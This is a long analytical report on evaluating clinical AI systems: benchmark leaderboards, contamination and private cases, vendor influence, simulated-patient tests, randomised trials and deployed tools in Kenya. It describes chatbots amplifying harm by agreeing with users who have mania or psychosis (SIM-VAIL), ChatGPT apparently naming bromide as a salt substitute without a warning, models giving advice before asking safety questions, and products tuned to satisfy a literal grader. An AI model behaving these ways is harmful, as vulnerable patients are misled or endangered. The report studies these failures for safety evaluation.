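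Some leaderboards with open cases also let submitters run the test themselves. *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, an academic leaderboard, accepts answers that submitters generate on their own computers, because its team lacks the computing power to test every proposed model. A submitter could therefore run a model several times and send in the best answers. MAST avoids this by sending the questions itself.

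Figures from Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, suggest how much a public test may flatter a model. Mercor wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA's image-based section and kept them private:

| Model | Public questions | Private questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% | 20.8 |
| Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% | 14.8 |
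| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 60.8% | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 12.1 |

The new questions may be harder, which would explain why every model did worse. Greater difficulty doesn't so easily explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from first place to third, but that change might be due to chance, because each private score is based on 200 questions and has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that private questions are worth having.

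### Two models that had the answers

NOHARM combines the two approaches. In June 2026 ARISE published 30 of the 100 cases with their rubrics and kept the other 70 private. Wu and colleagues then built two systems that had learned the public answers, to test whether this split would expose them.

They gave the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the public cases and their recommended answers with every question, and told it to use those answers where they applied. They trained the second, a small medical model called MedGemma 1.5 4B, on 330 examples, which matches 30 cases in eleven versions each. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the other systems in the study showed this pattern.

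The experiment is good evidence that the split can detect wholesale memorisation. It is weaker evidence that the split can detect milder contamination, because both systems had far more help than a model that saw a few of the cases in training. With 30 public cases, 70 private ones and a severe-error rate near 10%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 10 to 12 percentage points. A model that had learned enough to halve its error rate on the public cases would show a gap of only 5 points. Comparing F1 scores may reveal smaller gaps, since F1 uses more of each answer than a count of severe errors.

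Companies could also record the private cases during testing, because every run sends all 70 to their servers. ARISE asks for connections that store nothing, but an outsider can't confirm that companies honour the request. The earlier manual tests carried a similar risk, because an ordinary app may keep what its users type. If a company trained on both the public and private cases, its product would do well on both, with no gap between the scores.

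Comparing public and private scores would also fail to reveal a product tuned to the style of the rubric. The 30 public rubrics show what earns credit, such as spelling out warning signs for the patient or explicitly saying to stop the old drug when starting a new one. A company could instruct its model to include these every time, which would raise both scores together. Patients would benefit from the warning signs, but the instruction to stop the old drug might do little except satisfy a literal grader. To find out how much of the gain was real, testers would need a different benchmark that used other raters and another format.

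ARISE could reduce the effect of memorised public cases by ranking systems on the private cases alone. If a model made severe errors in 15% of cases, memorising the 30 public ones would lower its overall rate to 10.5%. In the July 2026 results, that rate would put it ahead of every general model except three of OpenAI's. Regularly replacing some private cases would help if a product had stored them, because it would do worse on the new ones. Ten new cases would need about 1,275 ratings, or about 21 hours of physicians' time at a minute each, plus the work of writing and reviewing the cases.

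### Who can refuse a test

The developers of most general models sell API access to the public, so anyone who can pay for it can test those models. Companies that make clinical tools typically don't sell public API access, so they can decide which researchers can run automated tests.

Jonathan Chen, one of ARISE's leaders, told Palmer that "not everybody was playing ball." The group published 30 sample cases, along with its rubrics and code, partly to show the reluctant companies that it wasn't trying to trick them. This helped persuade OpenEvidence and Doximity to join AMBOSS and Glass Health in the July edition, and it also brought outside scrutiny.

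The companies may be less willing next time. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company would decide "case by case" and would refuse multiple-choice benchmarks. He said it wanted to be "very vocal about giving them notes" on how to run a test properly. Doximity's chief executive, Jeff Tangney, said his company would be "selective". Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, said it assesses research requests carefully, and its chief medical officer pointed to the company's own validation framework.

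A company's advice can improve a test, because the company may know that an endpoint is faulty or that a case contradicts a new guideline. But if access to its product depends on accepting the advice, the company can shape the test without writing any of it. Researchers can protect themselves by publishing each suggestion and their response to it. They can also list the companies that declined to provide access, so that a product's absence isn't mistaken for an oversight.

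Researchers can still test a model without API access by typing cases into the ordinary product, as the NYU team did with every question. Manual entry is too slow to repeat at each release, so a company that withholds API access mainly avoids frequent testing.

### Who pays and advises the testers

A Stanford seed grant funded NOHARM, and US government agencies and charitable foundations supported individual researchers. AMBOSS's *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety* (2026) states that the company did not fund the study and that its staff had no part in the design or analysis.

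Some of the researchers have ties to companies whose models they tested. The first author, David Wu, is a paid consultant to Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. Two of the three senior authors, Ethan Goh and Adam Rodman, consult for Google and Google DeepMind as visiting researchers. Google also makes the models that grade the answers.

The results don't suggest favouritism. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate of severe errors in the main analysis, and OpenAI's models did better than Google's even when Google's models were the graders. Still, researchers who advise a developer may come to share its view of what a good answer looks like, and that would be hard to see in a ranking. The team replaced the grader with another company's model, but this checks for only part of the problem. A panel of physicians without such ties could also review the cases and the scoring rules.

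Hospitals can have competing interests too, so academic researchers aren't necessarily independent. NYU was developing its own clinical chatbot when its researchers compared general models with OpenEvidence. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence alleged that the researchers had asked for API access to build a competitor, that the company had declined, and that the study then "coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required. The allegation doesn't show that the results were wrong.

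### Ranks as advertisements

Companies that sell clinical tools turn leaderboard results into marketing within days. On 15 July 2026, two days after the new edition of the paper, Doximity announced that its product had outranked OpenEvidence and the leading general models. The announcement, Mullie's *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (2026), adds that "meaningful differences between clinical AI systems are becoming increasingly visible". However, the study had found no statistically significant difference among the four clinical tools. A nearly identical post in October, Phull's *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026), no longer mentions OpenEvidence, and the data support its narrower claim.

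AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) says that AMBOSS "ranks #1 again". Its product had the highest F1 score, 86.15%, and the lowest rate of severe errors, though its lead on severe errors could be due to chance. The "again" refers to its February claim to be first overall among 31 systems. But PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* had put AMBOSS second overall in the December edition, with 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases against 11.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For that claim, AMBOSS may have used a later version of the leaderboard or a different measure. A gap of 0.1 is meaningless, so neither system had a strong claim to first place.

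OpenEvidence (2026) advised readers to take NOHARM's benchmark results "with a grain of salt", then advertised another result from the same study. When physicians could use any resource, they used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their answers (45 of 202) and all other outside chatbots combined for 19.8% (40 of 202). A difference of five answers is weak evidence for the headline that physicians choose OpenEvidence over every other chatbot combined.

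OpenEvidence also seems inconsistent in its view of exam questions. It had criticised the NYU team for using MedQA, and in July Nadler ruled out access for multiple-choice tests. On 8 September, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. A perfect score means the model reproduced any mistakes in the answer key.

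In November, Medscape claimed a score of 88.6% on "NOHARM v2". The best competing score it cites, 86.2%, matches AMBOSS's result, which includes the private cases. A company that runs the benchmark itself has only the 30 public cases, so the two scores are comparable only if ARISE tested both systems. Medscape also claims 85.0% on HealthBench Professional, nearly 16 points above the best published competitor. Because that benchmark's cases and rubrics are public, such a large lead should be checked by rerunning the test on new cases. Both of Medscape's scores are for the underlying Clarus model, not the finished product.

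Leaderboards could prevent some of this by showing tied ranks. If the data can't distinguish the top four products, all four can share first place, and a company that claims to be the sole winner would contradict the leaderboard it cites.

### Academic, company and developer tests

The three main kinds of test have different weaknesses:

| | NOHARM | MedSafe-Dx | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
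| Who made it | Academic physicians | A clinical software company | A model developer |
| Cases | 100 rewritten consultations, 30 of them public | 900 simulated patients, all public | 525 clinicians' conversations, all public |
| Grading | Language models with physicians' ratings | Fixed rules | A language model with physicians' rubrics |
| Commercial ties | Some authors consult for developers | Sells software that does similar work | Sells some of the models tested |

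MedSafe-Dx tests whether a model can tell if a simulated patient needs prompt attention, and for what. A missed serious case is penalized seven times as heavily as a false alarm. A model still can't score well by always raising the alarm, because a program that flagged every patient as a possible heart attack would score 0 out of 100. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, missing 12 of the 640 serious cases. Cortico reports that the next four models scored too close to it to be separated.

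Cortico has a stake in the subject because it sells intake software that performs this kind of triage and a chat assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, as Van Oyen (2026) discloses in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*. Three of the four highest-scoring models also helped to build the current version of the test. The cases, rules and records are all public, so outsiders can look for any resulting bias, but a developer could also train on them. The simulated patients are tidier than real ones, and the answer key uses fixed severity levels for each disease, adjusted from the literature, instead of physicians' judgements of each patient.

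Omar, a physician and researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, proposes a standing open platform called ClinSafe in *The missing safety net for medical AI*. It would include more than 1,000 scenarios from emergency medicine, radiology, oncology and primary care, with versions that differ only in the patient's demographic details. A hospital's IT team could run it in an afternoon, and a public leaderboard would cover at least ten models. Omar asked for $25,000: $10,000 for model fees, $8,000 for a part-time research assistant, $3,500 for hosting, $2,000 for documentation and launch, and $1,500 for travel. The lab had also applied for much larger grants but had received none of that money when Omar posted the proposal.

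Omar overstates the gap by claiming that no open, standardised and continuously maintained safety benchmark exists for clinical AI. MAST already meets much of that description, though its main test isn't designed to compare advice given to different groups of patients. ClinSafe would fill that narrower gap, and its scenarios could draw on the research group's earlier experiments.

The budget looks too small for the rest of the plan. It has no separate item for physicians, and the timetable allows two months to curate and validate all the scenarios, about 25 per working day. The assistant's pay is $8 per scenario. That might be enough to package existing material, but not to have several physicians judge each scenario independently, as NOHARM did. The budget also doesn't cover upkeep after the first six months, when guidelines will have changed and the open scenarios may have entered training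 data.

### The case for involving developers

Developers can test a model before releasing it and hold it back if it fails, while academics and other outside groups usually have to wait for the release. Medscape says that it checks its product's answers against 16 criteria and repeats the check after each change. Developers can also afford to hire more physicians. OpenAI used 262 for HealthBench, nine times as many as were on NOHARM's rating panel.

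Companies also know what their users ask. Palmer recounts that OpenEvidence approached a second group of researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared, and that they published a comparison less than two weeks later. The comparison used more than 600 questions from the product's users. Outside researchers could hardly have collected those questions, or worked as fast, without the company.

The same study also illustrates the objection. OpenEvidence's product won, but according to Spichak the company had supplied the questions, helped to design and carry out the data collection, and paid the physicians who judged the answers. TechTarget reports that the company later described the study's standard as the one by which "clinical tools should ultimately be judged". The physicians did not know which system had written each answer, which guards against favouritism in the grading but not against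 bias in the choice of questions. Users of a product tend to ask it the kinds of question it answers well.

A better arrangement would let developers contribute without controlling the result. OpenEvidence could provide a large set of user questions with patients' details removed. Outside researchers could then draw a random sample from it and add questions from users of competing products. Developers could provide dated versions of their products, early access and connections that store no data, and comment on errors before publication. The researchers would choose the cases and the grader, pay the physicians, and commit in advance to publishing every result. A company could still refuse these terms, but hospitals can make participation a condition of buying its product.

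## Simulated patients, real patients and physicians

Most of the tests behind these leaderboards give a model a complete case description and grade one reply. People who consult a chatbot rarely provide that much information; they start by describing a complaint in a few words and leave out facts they don't know are important. They also decide for themselves which advice to follow. Testers can simulate some of this behavior by having a second language model play the patient, but they need a trial with people to measure how people actually behave.

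### One model as patient, another as clinician, a third as grader

In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for history-taking, the part of a consultation in which a clinician asks about symptoms. Several of them work for Ufonia, a British company that makes an automated telephone assistant for patients.

AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist began by listing 17 kinds of patient behaviour, such as changing the subject or mentioning an emergency, and 28 ways a clinician should respond. They then examined the correct responses using a safety engineering method in which set keywords prompt ideas about how each one could fail, and identified 40 hazards.

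To test one hazard, the software has Llama 3.3 70B play the patient and assigns it a medical background, a mood and something to do during the conversation. The model under test plays the clinician. Its instructions contain the purpose of the call, a checklist of symptoms, guidance on emergencies and rules of conversation. When the conversation ends, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the transcript, decides whether the clinician avoided the hazard, and gives its reasons.

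Lim and colleagues ran each of 14 hazards three times in each of ten clinical areas, for a total of 420 conversations per model and 2,100 across the five models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69% of its conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama 3 70B 47% and Llama 3 8B 20%. These models are now old, but the results by hazard are still interesting. The models were good at not pretending to be human (81%) and very bad at handling emergencies. On average they passed 33% of conversations with an emergency unrelated to the purpose of the call, and 18% of those with a related one. The two Llama models lowered both averages. The other three averaged 52% on unrelated emergencies, but none passed more than 30% on related ones. A model may be able to list the dangerous symptoms after a cataract operation and still continue with its checklist when the patient mentions one.

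The grader was too strict, which makes all these figures look worse than they should. In a check on 240 transcripts, it caught nearly every hazard the team had planted but also failed 16% of safe conversations. At that rate, a flawless clinician would score only about 84%, and Gemini's 69% would correspond to a true pass rate of roughly 82%. The best result on related emergencies would rise only from 30% to about 36%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own conversations, so its first place is uncertain.

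It is harder to check whether the simulated patient behaves like a real one. Lim and colleagues showed 13 members of the public four pairs of transcripts, each pairing a simulated conversation with a real one between a patient and a clinician. In three of the four pairs, most participants thought the simulated conversation was more realistic. Some expected a realistic patient to give short, precise answers, while others expected vague ones. The team concludes that there is no single standard of realism and that a simulator should produce varied patients. The results could also mean that people can't judge realism by reading transcripts, since they so often rated the simulated conversation as more realistic.

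### Advice before questions

A test with one reply can record whether the model asked a question, but not whether it asked the right ones in time. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped dose of insulin and abnormal breathing, which together suggest ketoacidosis.

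On 28 July 2026, the team ran the cases on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the model behind OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias that day. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, all three models did so, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. In the case of a sore leg that later showed signs of a blood clot, all three began with advice for a muscle strain.

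In the case that began with chest pain, by contrast, all three models opened with a list of warning signs and asked questions. They were therefore most careful when the patient's first words sounded alarming, and a test made up of textbook emergencies would not reveal that they were less careful in other cases.

Hua and colleagues don't count early advice as an error in itself, because a patient who is vomiting may reasonably want to know what to drink. The advice becomes dangerous when the patient reads the first paragraphs, concludes that the illness is food poisoning and closes the chat. The models corrected explicitly unsafe plans, such as sleeping it off, in 8 of 9 combinations, but they could do so only because the patient stayed in the chat and mentioned the plan.

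The team then repeated the runs with a standing instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, challenge risky plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. The models no longer gave early advice in any of the 12 conversations, and 10 conversations contained a summary, where none had before. The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than the choice of questions, since only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the first turn.

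In these runs the patient's messages followed a fixed script, so the patient mentioned the diabetes whether or not the model asked about it. A fixed script makes models easy to compare because they all get the same information, but it doesn't penalize a model for failing to ask. For two of the cases, Hua and colleagues therefore also used a simulated patient who answered only what it was asked. With this patient too, the instruction did not reliably get the models to ask for the decisive facts.

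The study used four cases and one run of each, so it can't rank the models or estimate how often this happens. It does show that models in use in the summer of 2026 still behaved this way.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

In mental health conversations, a chatbot reply that is harmless by itself can be harmful after several similar ones. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with mania who describes exciting plans and little need for sleep. The chatbot responds enthusiastically, which encourages the person to do more, and the chatbot then responds enthusiastically again.

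The SIM-VAIL test appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and later in *Nature Medicine*. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The conversations were unscripted and lasted at most ten turns, with a median of eight. The simulated user was told not to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so bad replies were not simply compliance with such requests. A grading model scored the chatbot's behaviour on scales from 1 to 10.

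On average, scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, and they rose fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some deteriorated early or gradually, and some recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models did better than older ones, except for the two Grok models.

The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) reports that in 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored 7 or more with at least one turn still to come. This happened in only 2 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations, compared with 516 of the other 720. Claude's lead deserves some caution, because Claude also played the user and a reviewer noticed that it rated its own replies more leniently than GPT-5.2 did. However, the overall scores from a Claude grader and a GPT grader correlated at 0.9.

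One reviewer objected that rising scores don't prove a loop, because a chatbot might get worse as any conversation with a person in crisis gets longer, whatever that person says. In response, the team took the first seriously concerning reply in each eligible conversation and replaced the user's message before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply scored much lower. The team also replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was 0.68 points less concerning than in the original version, and the difference was still 0.42 points four turns later.

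This is good evidence that each reply depends on what came before, which tests of single replies could not have shown. But one safer reply has a modest effect on a 1-to-10 scale. The University of Oxford described it as a route towards improvement, which is fair if developers don't expect a single correction to fix a conversation.

Reviewers also asked for more human checks, and 27 clinicians then rated samples of the exchanges. They gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.14 out of 5 for realism. Their scores for the chatbots' behaviour correlated with the grader's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. The grader is therefore about as good as one more clinician, but clinicians disagree a lot on this question. The 27 clinicians rated individual exchanges, so the realism score doesn't show whether a real person would keep pressing for the same thing through ten turns, as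 SIM-VAIL's users are instructed to do.

For that reason, the university warns against treating the results as a measure of how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The results could overstate that frequency because the simulated users push so hard, or understate it for people who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot over months.

### The Oxford trial with 1,298 people

Tests with simulated patients would be a good substitute for trials if they predicted what happens with real patients. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked this in a randomised trial published in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

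According to Hua and colleagues, the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap was narrower for the choice of care. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

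A hospital that had tested the models alone would have expected them to help a great deal. Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated users predicted the failures with real users. The simulated users did better than the real ones, which isn't surprising, because a language model that has read the scenario will usually describe it in full sentences, mention the relevant symptoms and understand the reply.

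Outside medicine, simulation can underestimate or overestimate how well AI agents do with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often agents completed tasks with simulated users and with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. On moderately difficult tasks, where they succeeded with about 60% of simulated users, they succeeded with 39.0% of real ones. Testers therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

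Simulated patients remain useful for finding faults. If a model ignores a simulated patient who mentions sudden loss of vision, the developer should fix this before a trial. A good result with simulated patients is much weaker evidence, because real people may have difficulties that the simulation left out.

The Oxford trial was itself partly a simulation, because its participants were pretending to be ill. A person in real pain knows things about it that no scenario contains, but may be too frightened or tired to type them. The trial doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

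### Physicians with GPT-5.4

Physicians should be better able than the public to use a model's advice, since they know which facts to give it and can understand the answer. Wu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with the 100 base cases of NOHARM. They recruited 105 US physicians in general fields, mostly internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Two did not finish, and the team excluded two more who spent an extremely short or long time on their cases. About half of the remaining 101 worked at academic medical centres.

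Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the physician could use | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Resources | Internet search and medical references, without AI | 202 |
| AI-assisted | A chat window with GPT-5.4 | 202 |
| Any Resource | Anything, including chatbots and clinical AI tools | 202 |

In this crossover trial, every physician worked under all three conditions, so one who writes unusually thorough plans raises the results of all three alike. The order of the conditions varied so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them. The autograder that scores the models also scored the 606 plans by F1, using the same rubrics.

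Physicians did significantly better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. This comparison counts all physicians in the condition they were randomly assigned to, even if they didn't use the AI. The difference was larger between answers written with AI and answers written without it, but that is weaker evidence because the physicians who chose to use the model may have been more diligent, or may have used it for particular kinds of case.

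Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Physicians with AI still scored below many of the systems working alone. Seventy-two of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, in a total of 222 cases. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher. In the transcripts of many of these cases, GPT-5.4 recommended something appropriate that the physician left out of the plan, which may help explain the physicians' lower scores.

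The physicians also thought of things that the model had missed. The team calculated how each physician would have scored by adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plan. These combined plans scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the advice GPT-5.4 had given them. In the earlier invented case of giant cell arteritis, a physician might recommend steroids and a biopsy, while the model recommends steroids, a blood sugar check and bone protection. Together, the two plans cover all four needed actions.

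The calculation gave a favorable result because most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so adding advice usually helps. This does not mean that doctors should copy every recommendation, because they would also copy the occasional dangerous one. Copying everything would do more harm with a model that often recommends harmful treatments.

The grading may also have exaggerated some of the differences. Physicians are used to writing short notes for colleagues who will understand them, so NOHARM's strict autograder could penalise them more heavily than a model that spells everything out. Part of the benefit of AI could also come from wording, if physicians copied the model's explicit phrases for things they would have done anyway. Wu and colleagues gave the physicians nearly the same instructions as the models, including the request for a complete plan, which reduces this problem but does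 not remove it. Other physicians could settle this by regrading a sample of the 606 plans less literally, without knowing how each was produced.

Carry-over between conditions could instead have made the benefit look smaller, because a physician who saw one of GPT-5.4's thorough plans in an early case may have written more thoroughly in a later case without AI. Even without these errors, the trial could not show whether patients would have done better, because it measured written plans. Answering that question would require studies in clinics.

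### The model, the user and the interface

When the Oxford team tested the models alone, the models received the whole scenario, but in the trial they received only what people typed. The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is therefore hard to blame on the users. A person without medical training can't know that a skipped insulin injection is the most important fact in the story, whereas a good clinician would ask about it.

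Stored conversations can help to separate the causes. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and 65 end up with the wrong answer. In this invented example, a physician reads the 65 transcripts and sorts them:

| What the transcript shows | Conversations | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive fact never came up | 30 | A model that asks better questions, or a form that prompts for them |
| The fact came up, but the model drew the wrong conclusion | 10 | A model with better medical judgement |
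| The model gave the right answer, but the person did not adopt it | 25 | Shorter replies with the main advice first |

A model with perfect medical judgement would avoid only the 10 errors in the second row. Exam questions measure little besides medical judgement, so a large improvement in exam scores could leave most of the errors in place.

The two trials and Hua and colleagues' experiment provide evidence about different rows. The Oxford result makes it unlikely that lack of medical knowledge was the main problem, at least in naming the condition, but the overall percentages don't show how much of the rest of the gap belongs in the first row and how much in the third. Much of what went wrong in the physicians' trial belongs in the third row, because the advice was on the screen but the physicians did not include it in the plan.

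Hua and colleagues' experiment concerns the interface, broadly defined as everything a company puts around a model. The same three models stopped giving advice too early once they had a short standing instruction, which a company could add in an afternoon without training anything. The instruction mostly did not fix their failure to ask about diabetes, so the cause is probably in the model itself, although a more specific instruction might have worked.

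Physicians may also have left out good advice because of the interface, which required them to read a chat reply and retype the useful parts into a plan. They may have disagreed with some suggestions, overlooked others, or thought others too obvious to write down, and a count of missing recommendations doesn't show which. A tool could instead compare the physician's draft with the model's list and flag each missing item for the physician to consider. Wu and colleagues found some support for this kind of second look when models reviewed each other's plans. Review by another company's model improved the result by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, although the benefit depended on having a strong model as the last reviewer. Nobody has tested whether physicians would accept such reminders or learn to dismiss them.

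### When a trial's models are out of date

The obvious objection to the Oxford trial is that its three models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models people use in December 2026. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and explain itself more clearly. Trials of medical language models often test outdated models, and such trials are also rare. Only 84 of the 11,628 records Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected were randomised trials. Among studies of safety guardrails, 0.71% used a randomised, controlled or other prospective design.

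Defenders of such trials reply that problems in how people interact with models may persist when newer models arrive. People will still leave out symptoms, skim long answers and trust their own first idea, whichever model they use. If so, the age of a trial would matter much less than the age of an exam score.

The evidence so far supports this reply only in part. In July 2026, models two years newer than those in the Oxford trial still gave advice before asking questions. Physicians left out good advice from GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models available in April. But most of the newer chatbots in SIM-VAIL behaved better over long conversations than their predecessors, and if a short standing instruction can remove a fault, that fault can hardly be a permanent feature of human behaviour. People's part in the problem will probably change slowly, but how a model handles it can change with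 every release.

A new trial could test the reply by randomly assigning people to an old model or a new one, with the same scenarios, screen and instructions. Llama 3 would be a good old model to use because researchers can still download and run it. The old models already identified 94.9% of the conditions on their own, so a newer one could improve very little on that measure by knowing more medicine. If people did much better with the new model, the improvement would have to come from the conversation, and the reply would be wrong. If they did about as badly, the reply would be right for the versions tested.

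Detecting a rise from 35% to 45% would take about 375 people per group, with one scenario each. Testing two models and a control group would therefore take about 1,125 people, fewer than took part in the Oxford study. A fourth group could use the new model after it had been instructed to ask questions first. This would show how much of any remaining gap a company could close without waiting for a better model.

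Such a trial doesn't have to take years. The physicians' trial ran in April 2026, and the results were public by mid-July. Having no patients to follow up saved most of the usual time, and the Oxford trial had none either. If the researchers kept the scenarios, software and scoring rules ready, they could put in a new model and recruit again, much as Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend.

The same trial could provide a fairer test of simulated patients. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would run every scenario with simulated users and publish the predicted success rate for each model. If the predictions ranked the models correctly several times in a row, testers could use simulation to screen new releases between trials, even if the predicted rates were consistently too high.

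## Evidence from deployed systems and its use by regulators

A trial with written scenarios leaves out every question its designers didn't think of. Observing a system in ordinary use can reveal those questions, and it involves real patients whose recovery can be checked. These observations usually lack a comparison group, so nobody knows how the same patients would have done without the system. They often also lack a count of all uses and a record of which model version gave the answers.

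### One case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he feared his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They traced his illness to bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the normal maximum is 7.3. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had eaten sodium bromide bought online for three months. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

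The case shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to serious harm, but it doesn't establish exactly what ChatGPT told the man. His doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

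A single case also cannot show how often harm occurs, because neither the number of people harmed nor the number who asked a chatbot for advice is known. Doctors publish a case when a type of poisoning has become rare, but a man who stayed at home with chest pain on a chatbot's advice would look like any other patient who came in late, so his case would probably go unreported.

Individual success stories don't show how often an AI tool helps. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a Nairobi clinician, Vyonne Njeri, describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. An AI tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart problem that Njeri says she would have missed.

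Testers can still turn the bromide case into a test in which a user asks what to eat instead of chloride. The rubric would require the model to warn against bromide and ask why the user wants a substitute. Few benchmark authors would have invented this case. Running the test repeatedly on each model release would give a failure rate for that question, which the case report can't provide.

### Counting harmful advice in Kenya

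Njeri works for Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o without the patients' names and returns advice. Because the tool is part of the electronic record, researchers can count how often clinicians use it.

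Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed the first version of the system, which clinicians had to open with a click. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Physicians checked 1,469 of these records and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), of which 37 raised major concerns. In 67 cases, the clinician appeared to have followed the advice at least partly. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

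The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 records. The balance between the two counts appears favourable, but it doesn't account for how serious each risk was. Clinicians often failed to reject harmful recommendations, adopting 58% of them. The tool reduced the risk in only about a fifth of the clinicians' notes that contained one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier internal audit of the same version, in which Penda's quality team rated 99 responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 would be about 3 in 10,000. The two teams therefore probably applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of response. A clinic's count of its own unsafe answers may not match an outside panel's.

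### The 2025 Penda study

Korom and colleagues then studied a second version, which checks notes automatically as the clinician finishes each part of the record. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell means advice is available, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579.

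OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda, so this was not an independent evaluation. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which gives some protection against bias. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March, once Penda had begun coaching clinicians to act on the alerts, those with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

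| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors therefore either did little harm or did harm that a phone call after eight days would not reveal. The figure with the tool was 3.8%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

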